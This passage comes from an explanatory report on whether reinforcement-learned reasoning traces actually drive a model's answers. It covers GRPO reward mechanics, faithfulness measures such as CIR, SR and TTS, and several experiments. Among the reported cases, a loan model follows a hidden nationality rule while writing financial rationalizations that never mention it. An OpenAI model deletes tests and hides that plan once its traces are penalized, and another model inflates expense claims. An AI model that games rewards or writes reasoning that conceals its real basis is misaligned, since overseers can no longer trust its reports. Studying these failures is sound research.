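When P and D are equal, smaller influences determine which traces the model keeps. One comes from GRPO, which divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length. If two correct rollouts have 20 and 200 tokens and the same advantage, each token of the shorter one gets ten times the weight. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, point out that this favours shorter correct answers and penalises long wrong answers less per token. A short restatement of the question would therefore be favoured over a full calculation. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

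Developers can also penalize length directly. If each token costs c, a reasoned trace earns more on average only when

P − D > c × (number of extra tokens)

With a penalty of 0.001 per token, 200 extra tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 0.2, which they do on the hard question in the table but not on the easy one. The penalty removes useless text, but if the model also needs a trace to earn the format reward, the least penalized way to earn it on easy questions is to write the shortest trace that the checker accepts.

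Another common influence is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained model's probabilities depart from the original ones, and a coefficient β sets its strength. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that maximizes the reward minus this penalty:

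trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r ÷ β)

Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities. Suppose the starting model writes reasoned and decorative traces equally often and answers correctly after 90% of the reasoned ones and 30% of the decorative ones. Among its right answers, reasoned traces outnumber decorative ones by three to one. With a small β, nearly all outputs of the ideal trained model are right, but the ratio is still three to one, so about a quarter of its outputs have a decorative trace followed by a right answer. This assumes that the network can learn to answer correctly without help from the trace.

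The penalty also discourages the model from abandoning reasoning altogether. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which describes a method of training without known answers, proves that the penalty for doing so grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the collapsed text differs from the starting model's usual text at a constant fraction of positions. Under this assumption, the penalty protects text that resembles the starting model's reasoning, whether or not the answer depends on that text.

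Real training often departs from the ideal formula. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that cannot represent the ideal distribution tends to collapse onto a few of the equally rewarded outputs when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Liu and colleagues did for Dr. GRPO. Chance may then determine which of two equally rewarded traces becomes dominant, although the one the starting model writes more often starts with an advantage.

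### The loan-approval experiment

In a LessWrong post titled *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues describe work they call preliminary, in which they trained a model on a task it could solve without reasoning and looked at what happened to the traces. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. It had to approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, and to write its analysis and its recommendation in separate tags.

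The hidden rule had nothing to do with repayment. In the main experiment, the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The researchers used GRPO with eight rollouts per application, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and three rewards:

| Reward | Maximum | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 | reasoning and recommendation in the right tags |
| Valid answer | 0.5 | recommendation is "approve" or "reject" |
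| Correctness | 2.0 | recommendation follows the hidden rule |

A rollout could therefore earn 1.0 for its form alone. Once all eight rollouts earned that amount, it cancelled out of the advantage, which then depended only on agreement with the rule.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it about 99.5% of the time on 2,000 new applications. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the responses gave nationality as a reason, and the researchers report that the trained model never did so explicitly. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in summaries of the application.

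The traces gave ordinary financial reasons, which changed to suit the verdict. The researchers submitted the same application twice, once for a Canadian and once for an American. The applicant was 65 and spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The Canadian's trace described the deficit as a minor concern and the loan as small compared with his income, while the American's described the deficit as a sign of financial strain and the loan as a significant share of his income.

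The choice of model may have contributed to this. Arditi and colleagues note that developers had already trained the model to behave acceptably in conversation, which may discourage it from citing nationality as a reason to refuse a loan. If no rollout states the rule, GRPO cannot reinforce stating it.

### Vestigial reasoning

A second LessWrong post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, uses this experiment to explain how useless reasoning can survive training. The title compares such text to vestigial organs, which persist through evolution after losing their function.

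At first, the model approves some Canadians by chance, after writing about their income or job. These rollouts receive a high reward, and GRPO reinforces all their tokens, so the approval and the remarks about income both become more probable. The network also learns to connect "Canadian" with "approve" internally. A trace that stated the rule would lead to the same approval, but once the internal connection is reliable, stating the rule adds no reward, because D (in the notation above) has risen to match P.

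The post describes this as a race between explicit and internal reasoning. When training converges, the current mixture of traces stays as it is. This is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages. If all eight rollouts are right and well-formed, their rewards are equal and every advantage is 0, so those rollouts give no signal to change the text, apart from any KL penalty.

The post's central claim is that training reinforces text that correlates with reward, even if the text did not cause the success. That is correct, but GRPO limits how such a correlation can arise. It compares only rollouts for the same question, which differ only in their sampled tokens. Over many groups, a sentence that has no effect on the answer can correlate with success only if earlier tokens influenced both. For example, an opening remark about a stable job might make both praise for the applicant's education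 and an approval more likely. GRPO would then reinforce the praise even if it did not contribute to the approval.

Luck can also reward useless text in a small group. If only two of eight rollouts are right and both contain the same useless sentence, that sentence gets an advantage of +1.73. Over many groups such accidents average out, so text unrelated to success gets no consistent push in either direction and can remain.

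Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules based on other attributes, such as age, education or net income, and found some evidence that correlation plays a role. For each rule, they measured how strongly the use of that attribute in the trace correlated with a right answer before training. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often if the correlation was positive and less often if it was negative. These changes in citation were modest, even though the model's decisions came to follow nearly every rule almost perfectly.

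One rule was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned. Sensible reasoning about income led to the wrong verdict under this rule, so training discouraged it. The trained model's traces called deficits insignificant and surpluses too small to support a loan. GPT-4o-mini counted these traces as using net income because it was given one response at a time and couldn't detect that the arguments contradicted each other across applicants.

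*Vestigial reasoning in RL* applies the same explanation to an experiment at OpenAI in which a model could earn its reward on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model wrote short traces that stated this plan. When OpenAI also penalized traces that revealed the plan, the model wrote long traces that seemed to be attempts to solve the problem, then deleted the tests anyway. The post speculates that these long attempts were left over from a time when the model tried to solve the task before giving up.

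### Whether the loan decisions still depended on the traces

Arditi and colleagues had evidence against calling the trace "vestigial", which implies that it no longer does anything. They took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in each application, kept the original trace, and had the model write a new recommendation. If the model had ignored the trace and followed its rule, every recommendation should have changed, but about 85% stayed the same.

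Most of those traces affected the answer, so they were causally used by this report's definitions. They were still misleading, because a reader would wrongly conclude that the applicant's finances had decided the matter.

Commenters on the post questioned how much the 85% means. One pointed out that the traces in the examples end with a judgement such as "likely to repay the loan on time", which already restates the verdict. Keeping the trace therefore also keeps the decision, and 85% looks low. Another argued that the network settles on a decision from the nationality before it writes anything, writes a rationalization, and then derives the verdict from that text because doing so is a convenient shortcut. On this view, the verdict's dependence on the trace would disappear with longer or more varied training.

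In response to the second commenter, one of the researchers ran two more tests. When the model could add to the old trace before giving its recommendation, the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. When the researcher deleted the second half of the trace and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% stayed the same. So the model still took nationality into account as it wrote, and most recommendations followed the new nationality once the model had enough room for new reasoning. The tests don't show whether longer training would end the dependence.

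In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi also tested the model without a reasoning trace, requiring it to give its recommendation immediately. Agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original prompt, and to 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the model can usually follow the rule without a trace, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation.

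That conclusion is somewhat generous. There were about as many Canadians as Americans, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When the model answered without a trace, it kept roughly half of its advantage over guessing with the original prompt and just under two thirds with the modified one. It may have lost the rest because it had never answered without a trace in training, or because its decision depended partly on the trace. The swap test makes the second explanation plausible.

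A commenter on the same post described a clearer case, but gave no figures. The commenter had trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding it for larger payouts and penalizing it for openly planning to lie in its traces. The model inflated its claims after writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept doing so when the commenter deleted the traces. Because the reward depended on the content of the trace as well as the outcome, the case is weaker evidence about training with answer and format rewards alone.

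Another commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would persist if developers rewarded only outcomes, penalized length heavily and tested the model on familiar inputs. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but advised against one because it might teach the model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words. The author added that the model in the loan task would probably end up writing no trace, and that even an unreliable trace may contain some information about how the model used to approach such cases.

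The loan rule is so simple that the network can apply it in a single pass, which is not true of most problems that developers use to train reasoning. A reader asked whether vestigial text would also appear in a twenty-line mathematical proof. The author expected that it would, since the network might work out five lines at a time internally and still write all twenty. Deleting the whole trace would not reveal the unnecessary lines, because the network would still need the others.

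## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

Arditi and colleagues could test the loan model by swapping the applicant's nationality because they had chosen the hidden rule. For most questions, nobody knows beforehand what a model might rely on instead of its trace, so researchers usually cut the trace short or change some of its content, make the model answer immediately, and compare that answer with the original.

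### Cutting the trace at every token

Yu and colleagues measure the effect of cutting with a score they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The model first answers a question normally, after a trace of T tokens. The researchers then keep only the first k tokens, force the model to answer at that point, and record p(k), the probability it gives to its original answer. They repeat this for every k from 1 to T, compare each result with p(T), the probability after the whole trace, and average the differences:

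CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so the divergence depends on just two probabilities, a and b:

JS(a, b) = h((a + b)/2) − (h(a) + h(b))/2
h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

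Suppose two models answer the question about the baker's rolls with the same trace, "6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33". The table shows invented probabilities for the answer 33 and treats the trace as four tokens to keep the example short.

| Part of the trace kept | p(k), model that uses the trace | JS | p(k), model that does not | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 | 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.88 | 0.0007 |
| 6 × 8 = 48, | 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 0 |
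| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 0.89 | 0.0002 |
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.18** | | **0.0002** |

For the first entry, the midpoint of 0.10 and 0.90 is 0.5. Since h(0.5) is 1 and h(0.10) and h(0.90) are both 0.469, the divergence is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

CIR concerns the model's own answer, right or wrong, so an invalid trace can have a high CIR if the model relies on it.

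A trace can affect the answer and still get a low score. If a trace raised the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, but only at its last token, its CIR would be about 0.09. Many people would call that trace useful, but its score is below 0.1, a level Yu and colleagues use to identify low-scoring tasks. They don't state which logarithm they used. With natural logarithms, every score would be about 31% lower, and even a jump from 0.5 to 0.9 at the last token would score only about 0.1.

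The test can also err in the other direction. A model that has always answered after a complete trace may become less certain when interrupted, even if it didn't need the missing text. Arditi and colleagues explained the loan model's loss of accuracy this way. Such an effect would raise the CIR of a decorative trace.

### Reading the trace without the question

A trace can affect the answer and still be useless to a reader, like the filler tokens that helped a model multiply four-digit numbers. Yu and colleagues therefore added another score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete every exact copy of the model's answer from the trace and give what remains to a verifier, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini), once with the question and once without it. The verifier has instructions to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge, and reply "no answer found" if it can't reach an answer.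 If t′ is the trace without the answer, the score is:

SR = 1 if verifier(question, t′) = verifier(t′)
SR = 0 otherwise

Averaged over many traces, SR gives a task a score between 0 and 1. For the baker's rolls, a verifier that does as instructed would probably respond like this:

| Trace after deleting "33" | Verifier's answer with the question | Without the question | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = | 33 | 33 | 1 |
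| Multiply the trays by the rolls, then take away the rolls sold | 33 | no answer found | 0 |
| 15 − 6 = 9, 9 + 8 = 17 | 17 | 17 | 1 |

The last trace gets the full score even if the model went on to answer 33, because the formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. Yu and colleagues sometimes describe SR as measuring whether the verifier can recover the answer, which is a stricter condition than their formula. Under the formula, two replies of "no answer found" would also count as agreement. Vague traces scored near 0 in the experiments, so when the verifier could see the questions, it presumably answered most of them.

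Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score 1 with steps missing. They put more weight on low scores, which they take as good evidence that a trace is vague. A trace could also score well by repeating the whole question, so they wrote a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question too. They used it to check models they had trained with CIR or SR as an extra reward.

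The choice of verifier made little difference. Rescoring with GPT-4.1-mini gave changes in SR over training that had a correlation of 0.97 with those from GPT-4o-mini.

### Forty puzzle tasks

Yu and colleagues published their experiments at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took their tasks from the ReasoningGym library. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as more than 100 puzzle generators, each with a program that checks the answers. The generators can produce unlimited new puzzles, so a model can't succeed by memorizing a fixed set.

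Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from this library, including rotating a grid of numbers, decoding a Caesar cipher and working out how two people in a family are related. They preferred tasks that the model solved only some of the time before this training, so that it had something to learn. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model with 3 billion parameters that had not been trained to write a trace before its answer. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle and up to 1,024 tokens for the trace. The reward was the score from the task's checking program, between 0 and 1.

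Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. If training moved CIR up or down at random, it would fall on about 20 tasks. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since the researchers report repeated runs only for a later experiment.

Scores before training were a better predictor of scores after training. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, where 1 would mean that the tasks kept the same order. This fits how GRPO works, because it can only reinforce the kinds of traces that the model already writes.

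On a geometry task, the final traces contained slopes, equations of lines and the point where the lines meet, and both scores rose. On a task that requires a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to a list of the operations, with no intermediate grids. For a small sudoku, the trace contained a plan to deduce the missing numbers from the rules, but none of those numbers. For a task about counting the 1s in a binary number, a sample trace began with nonsense words, followed by a statement that one can count the digits.

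Yu and colleagues tested whether the model needed its traces by training more copies with the same settings but a prompt that required an immediate answer. They then compared the final accuracy of the two versions on each task. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the version with a trace was less accurate by 0.053 on average. On the other tasks, it was more accurate by 0.18.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the CIR scores alone. The copies without a trace were trained to answer directly, so their results aren't distorted by unfamiliarity with that format, as the results of a cutting test can be. The comparison cannot show how the model with a trace reached any particular answer, since two models may learn different methods for the same task. But it gives a rough estimate of P − D, the gain in accuracy from a reasoned trace over a decorative one, which determines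 whether GRPO favours reasoning. On the low-scoring tasks, the estimate is close to zero or slightly negative, so the answer reward did not favour traces that affected the answer.

The tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points were an exception, because both scores reliably improved on them. Of the tasks with smaller gains, 63% ended with a lower SR. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but had no clear relation to gains in CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance).

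Yu and colleagues ran the same tasks on three other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B still had a CIR near 0 on some tasks, but its SR rose on more tasks than the smaller models' SR did. Llama-3.2-3B, from a different developer, also had low scores on many tasks and produced the clearest example of a decorative trace.

### A copied placeholder

In a futoshiki puzzle, the player fills a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and every "greater than" or "less than" sign between neighbouring cells is correct. Yu and colleagues used a prompt very close to DeepSeek-AI's, including the placeholder "reasoning process here". By the end of training, Llama-3.2-3B's whole trace for futoshiki was those three words.

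A tag checker would accept this trace, but its content does not help. We can tell without cutting the trace, because the same words appear before every puzzle and so carry no information about any of them.

One possible cause is GRPO's division by length, which favours short correct rollouts. Yu and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen2.5 models on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. The traces hardly changed. Under both methods, Qwen2.5-3B wrote for futoshiki that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell, while for the equation 91a + 101 = 2103 it subtracted 101 and then divided by 91 to get 22. The comparison rests on sample traces, but it suggests that the kind of task matters more here than the division by length.

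A few supervised examples raised both scores on tasks where they had been close to zero, so an inability to write better traces is not a sufficient explanation either.

### Harder mathematics

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on level 5 of the MATH benchmark, its hardest competition problems, and there the scores rose together with accuracy:

| MATH level 5 | Before training | After training |
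|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CIR | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| SR | 0.23 | 0.42 |

An answer reward can therefore make a model rely more on its trace. The model had little chance of solving these problems without written working, so P − D was probably large. The traces also became longer and more detailed.

The more detailed traces were not always valid. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a trace for a question about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculates its area as half of 6 × 1.5, and also gets 4.5. The wrong shape may have the right area by coincidence, or the network may have been already likely to output 4.5 and generated steps that led to it. In either case, the answer receives the full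 reward, and a verifier that followed the calculation could also get 4.5 and give the trace an SR of 1.

Other researchers have found more reliance on traces after this kind of training. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers with ordinary language models and with distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. It reports that reinforcement learning brought the causal relations in the reasoning process closer to the ideal, with consistent improvement during training, while the other models kept their defects. This conflicts with any general claim that rewarding answers makes them depend less on the trace, but it is easier to reconcile with the results of Yu and colleagues, who found improvement on some tasks and decline on others.

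Question difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, an early part of the trace was often enough to recover the model's final choice. On tasks where the model could reach the answer only by computing it step by step, the traces followed the model's changing beliefs more closely.

### When the answer settles early

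Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near 0 as a sign that the model's answer was settled before the trace began, but it could also have been settled early in the trace. Suppose a calculation takes 20 tokens, and the probability of the answer stays at 0.1 until it rises to 0.9 at the last token. If the trace ends there, CIR is (19/20) × 0.531, or about 0.50. If the model then writes another 180 tokens of checking that have no effect, CIR drops to (19/200) × 0.531, or about 0.05, even though the calculation was equally important in both cases.

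Such early jumps are common in larger reasoning models. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and looked for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in an answer. They call this sentence the commitment boundary, since the model rarely changed its answer afterwards. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the boundary came 43 to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the benchmark. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the boundary often came after only 13 to 23%.

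If the probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 at those points, the gemma traces would have a CIR of only about 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.23 to 0.36 for gpt-oss-20b. Yet all of these traces contained text that the model needed, because Scalena and colleagues had excluded questions that the model answered correctly without a trace, and traces that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their percentages therefore apply only to traces that mattered and don't measure how often a whole trace is decorative.

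To check the boundary, they also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
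|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because the model could still read the correct working when the errors came after the boundary, while the other condition left it no undamaged text. The last figure also complicates the claim that text after the boundary has little or no influence, since that text changed the answer in 28% of runs when half of its numbers were wrong. A model may be misled by a passage it doesn't need, so removing the passage and altering it can give different results.

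Early settling probably doesn't explain most of the low scores that Yu and colleagues found. It would produce long traces with a low CIR, but their low-scoring traces tended to be short. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the correlation between length and CIR was 0.7. The versions trained to answer immediately also did no worse, which suggests that the models didn't need even the opening sentences of their traces.

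Other models can settle on an answer and then write a long, correct trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model asked to find the fastest of five runners. After its first step, the probability of the right name was 0.97. The model then worked out the average speeds in ten more steps. All ten were arithmetically correct, but none moved the probability by more than 0.03, so by the cutting test the model did not use them.

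On a physics question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout its 15 steps, even though the calculation in the trace arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. The model then wrote that its result matched none of the options. A reader who checked the trace would have found the error, but it did not affect the model's preference among the options.

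### Altering one step at a time

CIR gives one score for the whole trace, so it can't show which steps matter. Zhao and colleagues developed a test for individual steps, treating each sentence as a step. They shift the sentence's numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3, which leaves the wording and length almost unchanged. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then force the model to answer.

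Altering only one step can fail to reveal that step's effect. Suppose a model has written "6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33" and then adds the check "33 + 15 = 48". An error in the check may not change the model's answer, because the earlier working already gives it. The check might still be useful if the earlier working were wrong, so Zhao and colleagues repeat the comparison with altered numbers in all the preceding steps. The table shows invented probabilities for the answer 33.

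| Earlier steps | Check | Model that uses the check | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| intact | altered | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| altered | intact | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| altered | altered | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The difference between the first two rows measures whether the step is necessary when the rest of the working is sound. The difference between the last two measures whether it is sufficient to bring the model back to its answer when the rest is unreliable. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of these differences:

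TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The model that uses the check scores ½ × (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31, and the model that ignores it scores 0. The formula discards the sign, so a step that makes the model less likely to give its final answer also counts as used.

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to about 1.1 trillion parameters, and treated a TTS of 0.005 or less as a sign that a step was decorative. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored in that range, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but not always.

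The scores were uneven within traces. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within the same trace, so a reader could not just discard the second half. The distribution was similar for commonsense questions, for which GPT-5 wrote subtly wrong versions of the steps.

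Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which look like the core of a mathematical solution, but some were self-checks. In one self-check, Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric simplification. When the researchers put wrong numbers into the check, the model's confidence in its answer changed by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. *Reasoning Theater*, by contrast, found that backtracking and sudden realizations usually accompany real changes in the model's internal belief about the answer. The findings are compatible, since a model may reconsider at some points and only appear to at others.

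The step test probably overstates the number of decorative steps, because Zhao and colleagues force the answer right after the step they are testing. Early in a long problem, the model may have almost no chance of giving its eventual answer, whether or not the step is correct. Both probabilities are then close to 0, and so is the score, even if the rest of the solution builds on that step. This could also explain why later steps scored higher on average in their data, while Scalena and colleagues found that text late in the trace made little difference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path. Scalena and colleagues object more generally to altering text, because the result depends on how the model interprets the altered version.

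Zhao and colleagues checked their scores by deleting steps. On MATH, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lower-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. However, the model had generated the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context, so a later step might contain the number 48 only because a deleted step had computed it.

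A training experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own traces with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. It then wrote shorter traces without assistance. On MATH, the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but these figures show a reduction of one third. The model evidently learned to answer without much of the text it used to write.

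The scores also correspond to a direction in the network's internal values, which Zhao and colleagues found by comparing high- and low-scoring steps. Shifting the values in that direction made a model more likely to use a step. In cases where a model had ignored its own correct self-check and answered wrongly, the shift led it to the right answer about 51% of the time at best.

The models in the ReasoningGym experiments were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These results partly address that limitation by showing that decorative steps also occur in much larger models. But a trace with 35% decorative steps may still contain the calculation that produced the answer, unlike the copied placeholder. The larger models have not had the same training on the same 40 tasks. That training could lead them to produce either useful or decorative traces, because they can write better reasoning but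 can also solve more of these puzzles without any.

### Whether the format reward is responsible

In the ReasoningGym experiments, Yu and colleagues used the prompt to require separate tags for the trace and the answer. They describe a reward based only on the answer and mention no separate format reward. Stojanovski and colleagues did use one when they trained models on their own ReasoningGym puzzles, with an answer reward of up to 1 and a format reward of up to 0.2. The training code from Yu and colleagues is public, so readers can check whether it includes a similar term.

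Going by the paper, the placeholder and the empty plans are decoration inside a required format, and a format reward was not needed to produce them. The answer reward may still have enforced some of the format, as answer rewards often do. The experiments cannot show whether a format reward would have made the traces more decorative, because no two runs differ only in that reward.

Such a pair would be easy to design. The same model would be trained on the same tasks, once with the format reward and once without, with CIR and SR measured throughout. Because GRPO scores each rollout relative to others on the same puzzle, the format reward could affect the traces directly only while some rollouts still break the format, and its effect would be strongest on puzzles where every answer is wrong.

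## Prolog programs that contain the answer but not the reasoning

No such pair of runs exists for Prolog programs either, but Mellgren and colleagues come fairly close. They trained the same model on the same questions with three sets of rewards. All three sets included format rewards, so the results can't isolate their effect, but only one set rewarded the program's structure.

The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. It wrote prose and then a Prolog program. The researchers' software ran the program and took the number it returned as the model's answer.

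The questions came from an existing version of GSM8K that pairs each of 7,473 word problems with a reference Prolog program. Mellgren and colleagues ran every reference program and compared its result with the official answer. They found 15 mismatches, 14 of them due to errors in the official answers. After correcting these, they used 2,500 problems for training and 375 for validation.

### Facts, rules and curly braces

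In a Prolog program, `total(60).` is a fact. A rule has a conclusion, then `:-`, then the conditions under which the conclusion holds. In these experiments the main rule is always called `solve`, and Prolog searches for a value that satisfies it. Capitalized words are variables, and lowercase words are names.

In Prolog, `X = 2 * 3` sets X to the expression "2 * 3" without calculating it. With the arithmetic library loaded, `{ X = 2 * 3 }` sets X to 6. On a question about the height of a plant, the model omitted the braces, so its program returned "2.0\*1.25\*36" instead of 90. The model wrote the same faulty line on its next attempt.

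A constant works with or without braces (`X = 6` and `{ X = 6 }` both return 6), so a program that hard-codes its answer is easier to get running than one that calculates it.

### Four prompts

Mellgren and colleagues wrote four prompts, and each model used the same prompt in training and in testing.

| Prompt | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| SP-Base | Short reasoning, then a program on a template that ends with `{X = final numeric answer}` |
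| SP-Struct | Step-by-step reasoning, then a program that defines any necessary constants or intermediate values and computes the answer in braces |
| SP-Declare | A named fact for every number in the problem, and no literal numbers in the "solve" rule |
| SP-Reflect | The same as SP-Struct, plus a review of the reasoning before the program |

The SP-Base template includes an instruction to give the final number. A model that writes `{X = 33}` for the problem about the baker's rolls is following that instruction, so hard-coding under this prompt isn't evidence that the rewards caused the behavior.

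### Three reward suites

Suite 1 combines a reward for the result with several rewards for form:

| Reward | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | The program returns the right number |
| | 1.0 | It returns a wrong number |
| | 0.5 | It runs but returns no number |
| Syntax | up to 1.0 | 0.2 for each typical Prolog feature, such as the line that loads the library, a "solve" rule or a full stop after a clause |
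| Loose format | 0.5 | A reasoning section comes before an answer section |
| Strict format | 0.5 | The whole output matches a line-by-line pattern |
| Tags | up to 0.5 | 0.125 for each of the four tags, minus a small penalty for text after the last one |

The maximum reward is 4.5 points, of which 2.5 depend only on form. A program that returns a wrong number still gets half the points of the correctness reward.

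Suite 2 adds a reward for resembling the reference program, which is the sum of two similarity scores. For the first, a small language model converts both programs into vectors, which are then compared. The second is the share of the reference program's predicate names (the names of its facts and rules, such as "trays" and "solve") that also appear in the model's program. The reward has a minimum of 0.5, so even an empty program earns half a point.

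The name comparison is fairly easy to satisfy. It matches any name followed by an opening bracket, including "use_module" and "library" in the first line of every program. For the baker's rolls, the program with three facts contains six such names. A program that only sets the answer to 33 contains three of them, so it would get half marks for predicate names.

Suite 3 adds a score for the program's structure and changes the weights during training:

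| Component | Share of the reward at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 15% | 45% |
| Structure | 15% | 25% |
| Similarity to the reference | 35% | 10% |
| Syntax | 10% | 10% |
| Format | 25% | 10% |

The weights follow an S-shaped curve, and about 90% of the change happens in the middle half of training. The software brings the five components to a common scale, weights them, and doubles the sum to give a final reward between 0 and 2.

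### The cake problem

Mellgren and colleagues print a sample answer from the model trained with SP-Struct and suite 1 to the following problem. Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the remaining cakes, and tomorrow she bakes a third of what is left. How many will she still have to bake?

The model solves the problem in prose. It works out that 30 cakes remain at first, then 15 after today's baking, then 10 after she bakes another 5. It then writes this program:

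```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

The program is well-formed and returns the right number, but it contains no 60, no halves and no third. An auditor who had only the program could not tell what the problem was about. For comparison, here is a constructed program that does the calculation:

```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
total(60).
solve(Left) :-
    total(T),
    { AfterFirst = T / 2 },
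    { AfterToday = AfterFirst / 2 },
    { Left = AfterToday - AfterToday / 3 }.
```

Under suite 1, both programs can earn the same reward. The table assumes full marks for form.

| Program | Correctness | Form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Sets the answer to 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Calculates 12 or sets the answer to 12 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Runs but returns no number | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

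A program with a wrong numerical answer can receive up to 78% of the maximum reward. Once every rollout receives the 2.5 points for form, those points cancel out when the advantage is computed, but the remaining reward differences still favour programs that hard-code a constant.

Suppose that four of eight rollouts hard-code the correct answer, 10, two calculate it correctly, and two try to calculate it but return no number because of a mistake in the Prolog code. The six correct rollouts each have an advantage of +0.58, and the two failures each have −1.73. The average advantage is therefore +0.58 for the hard-coded programs and −0.58 for the calculating ones, because writing out the calculation in Prolog adds a risk of failure.

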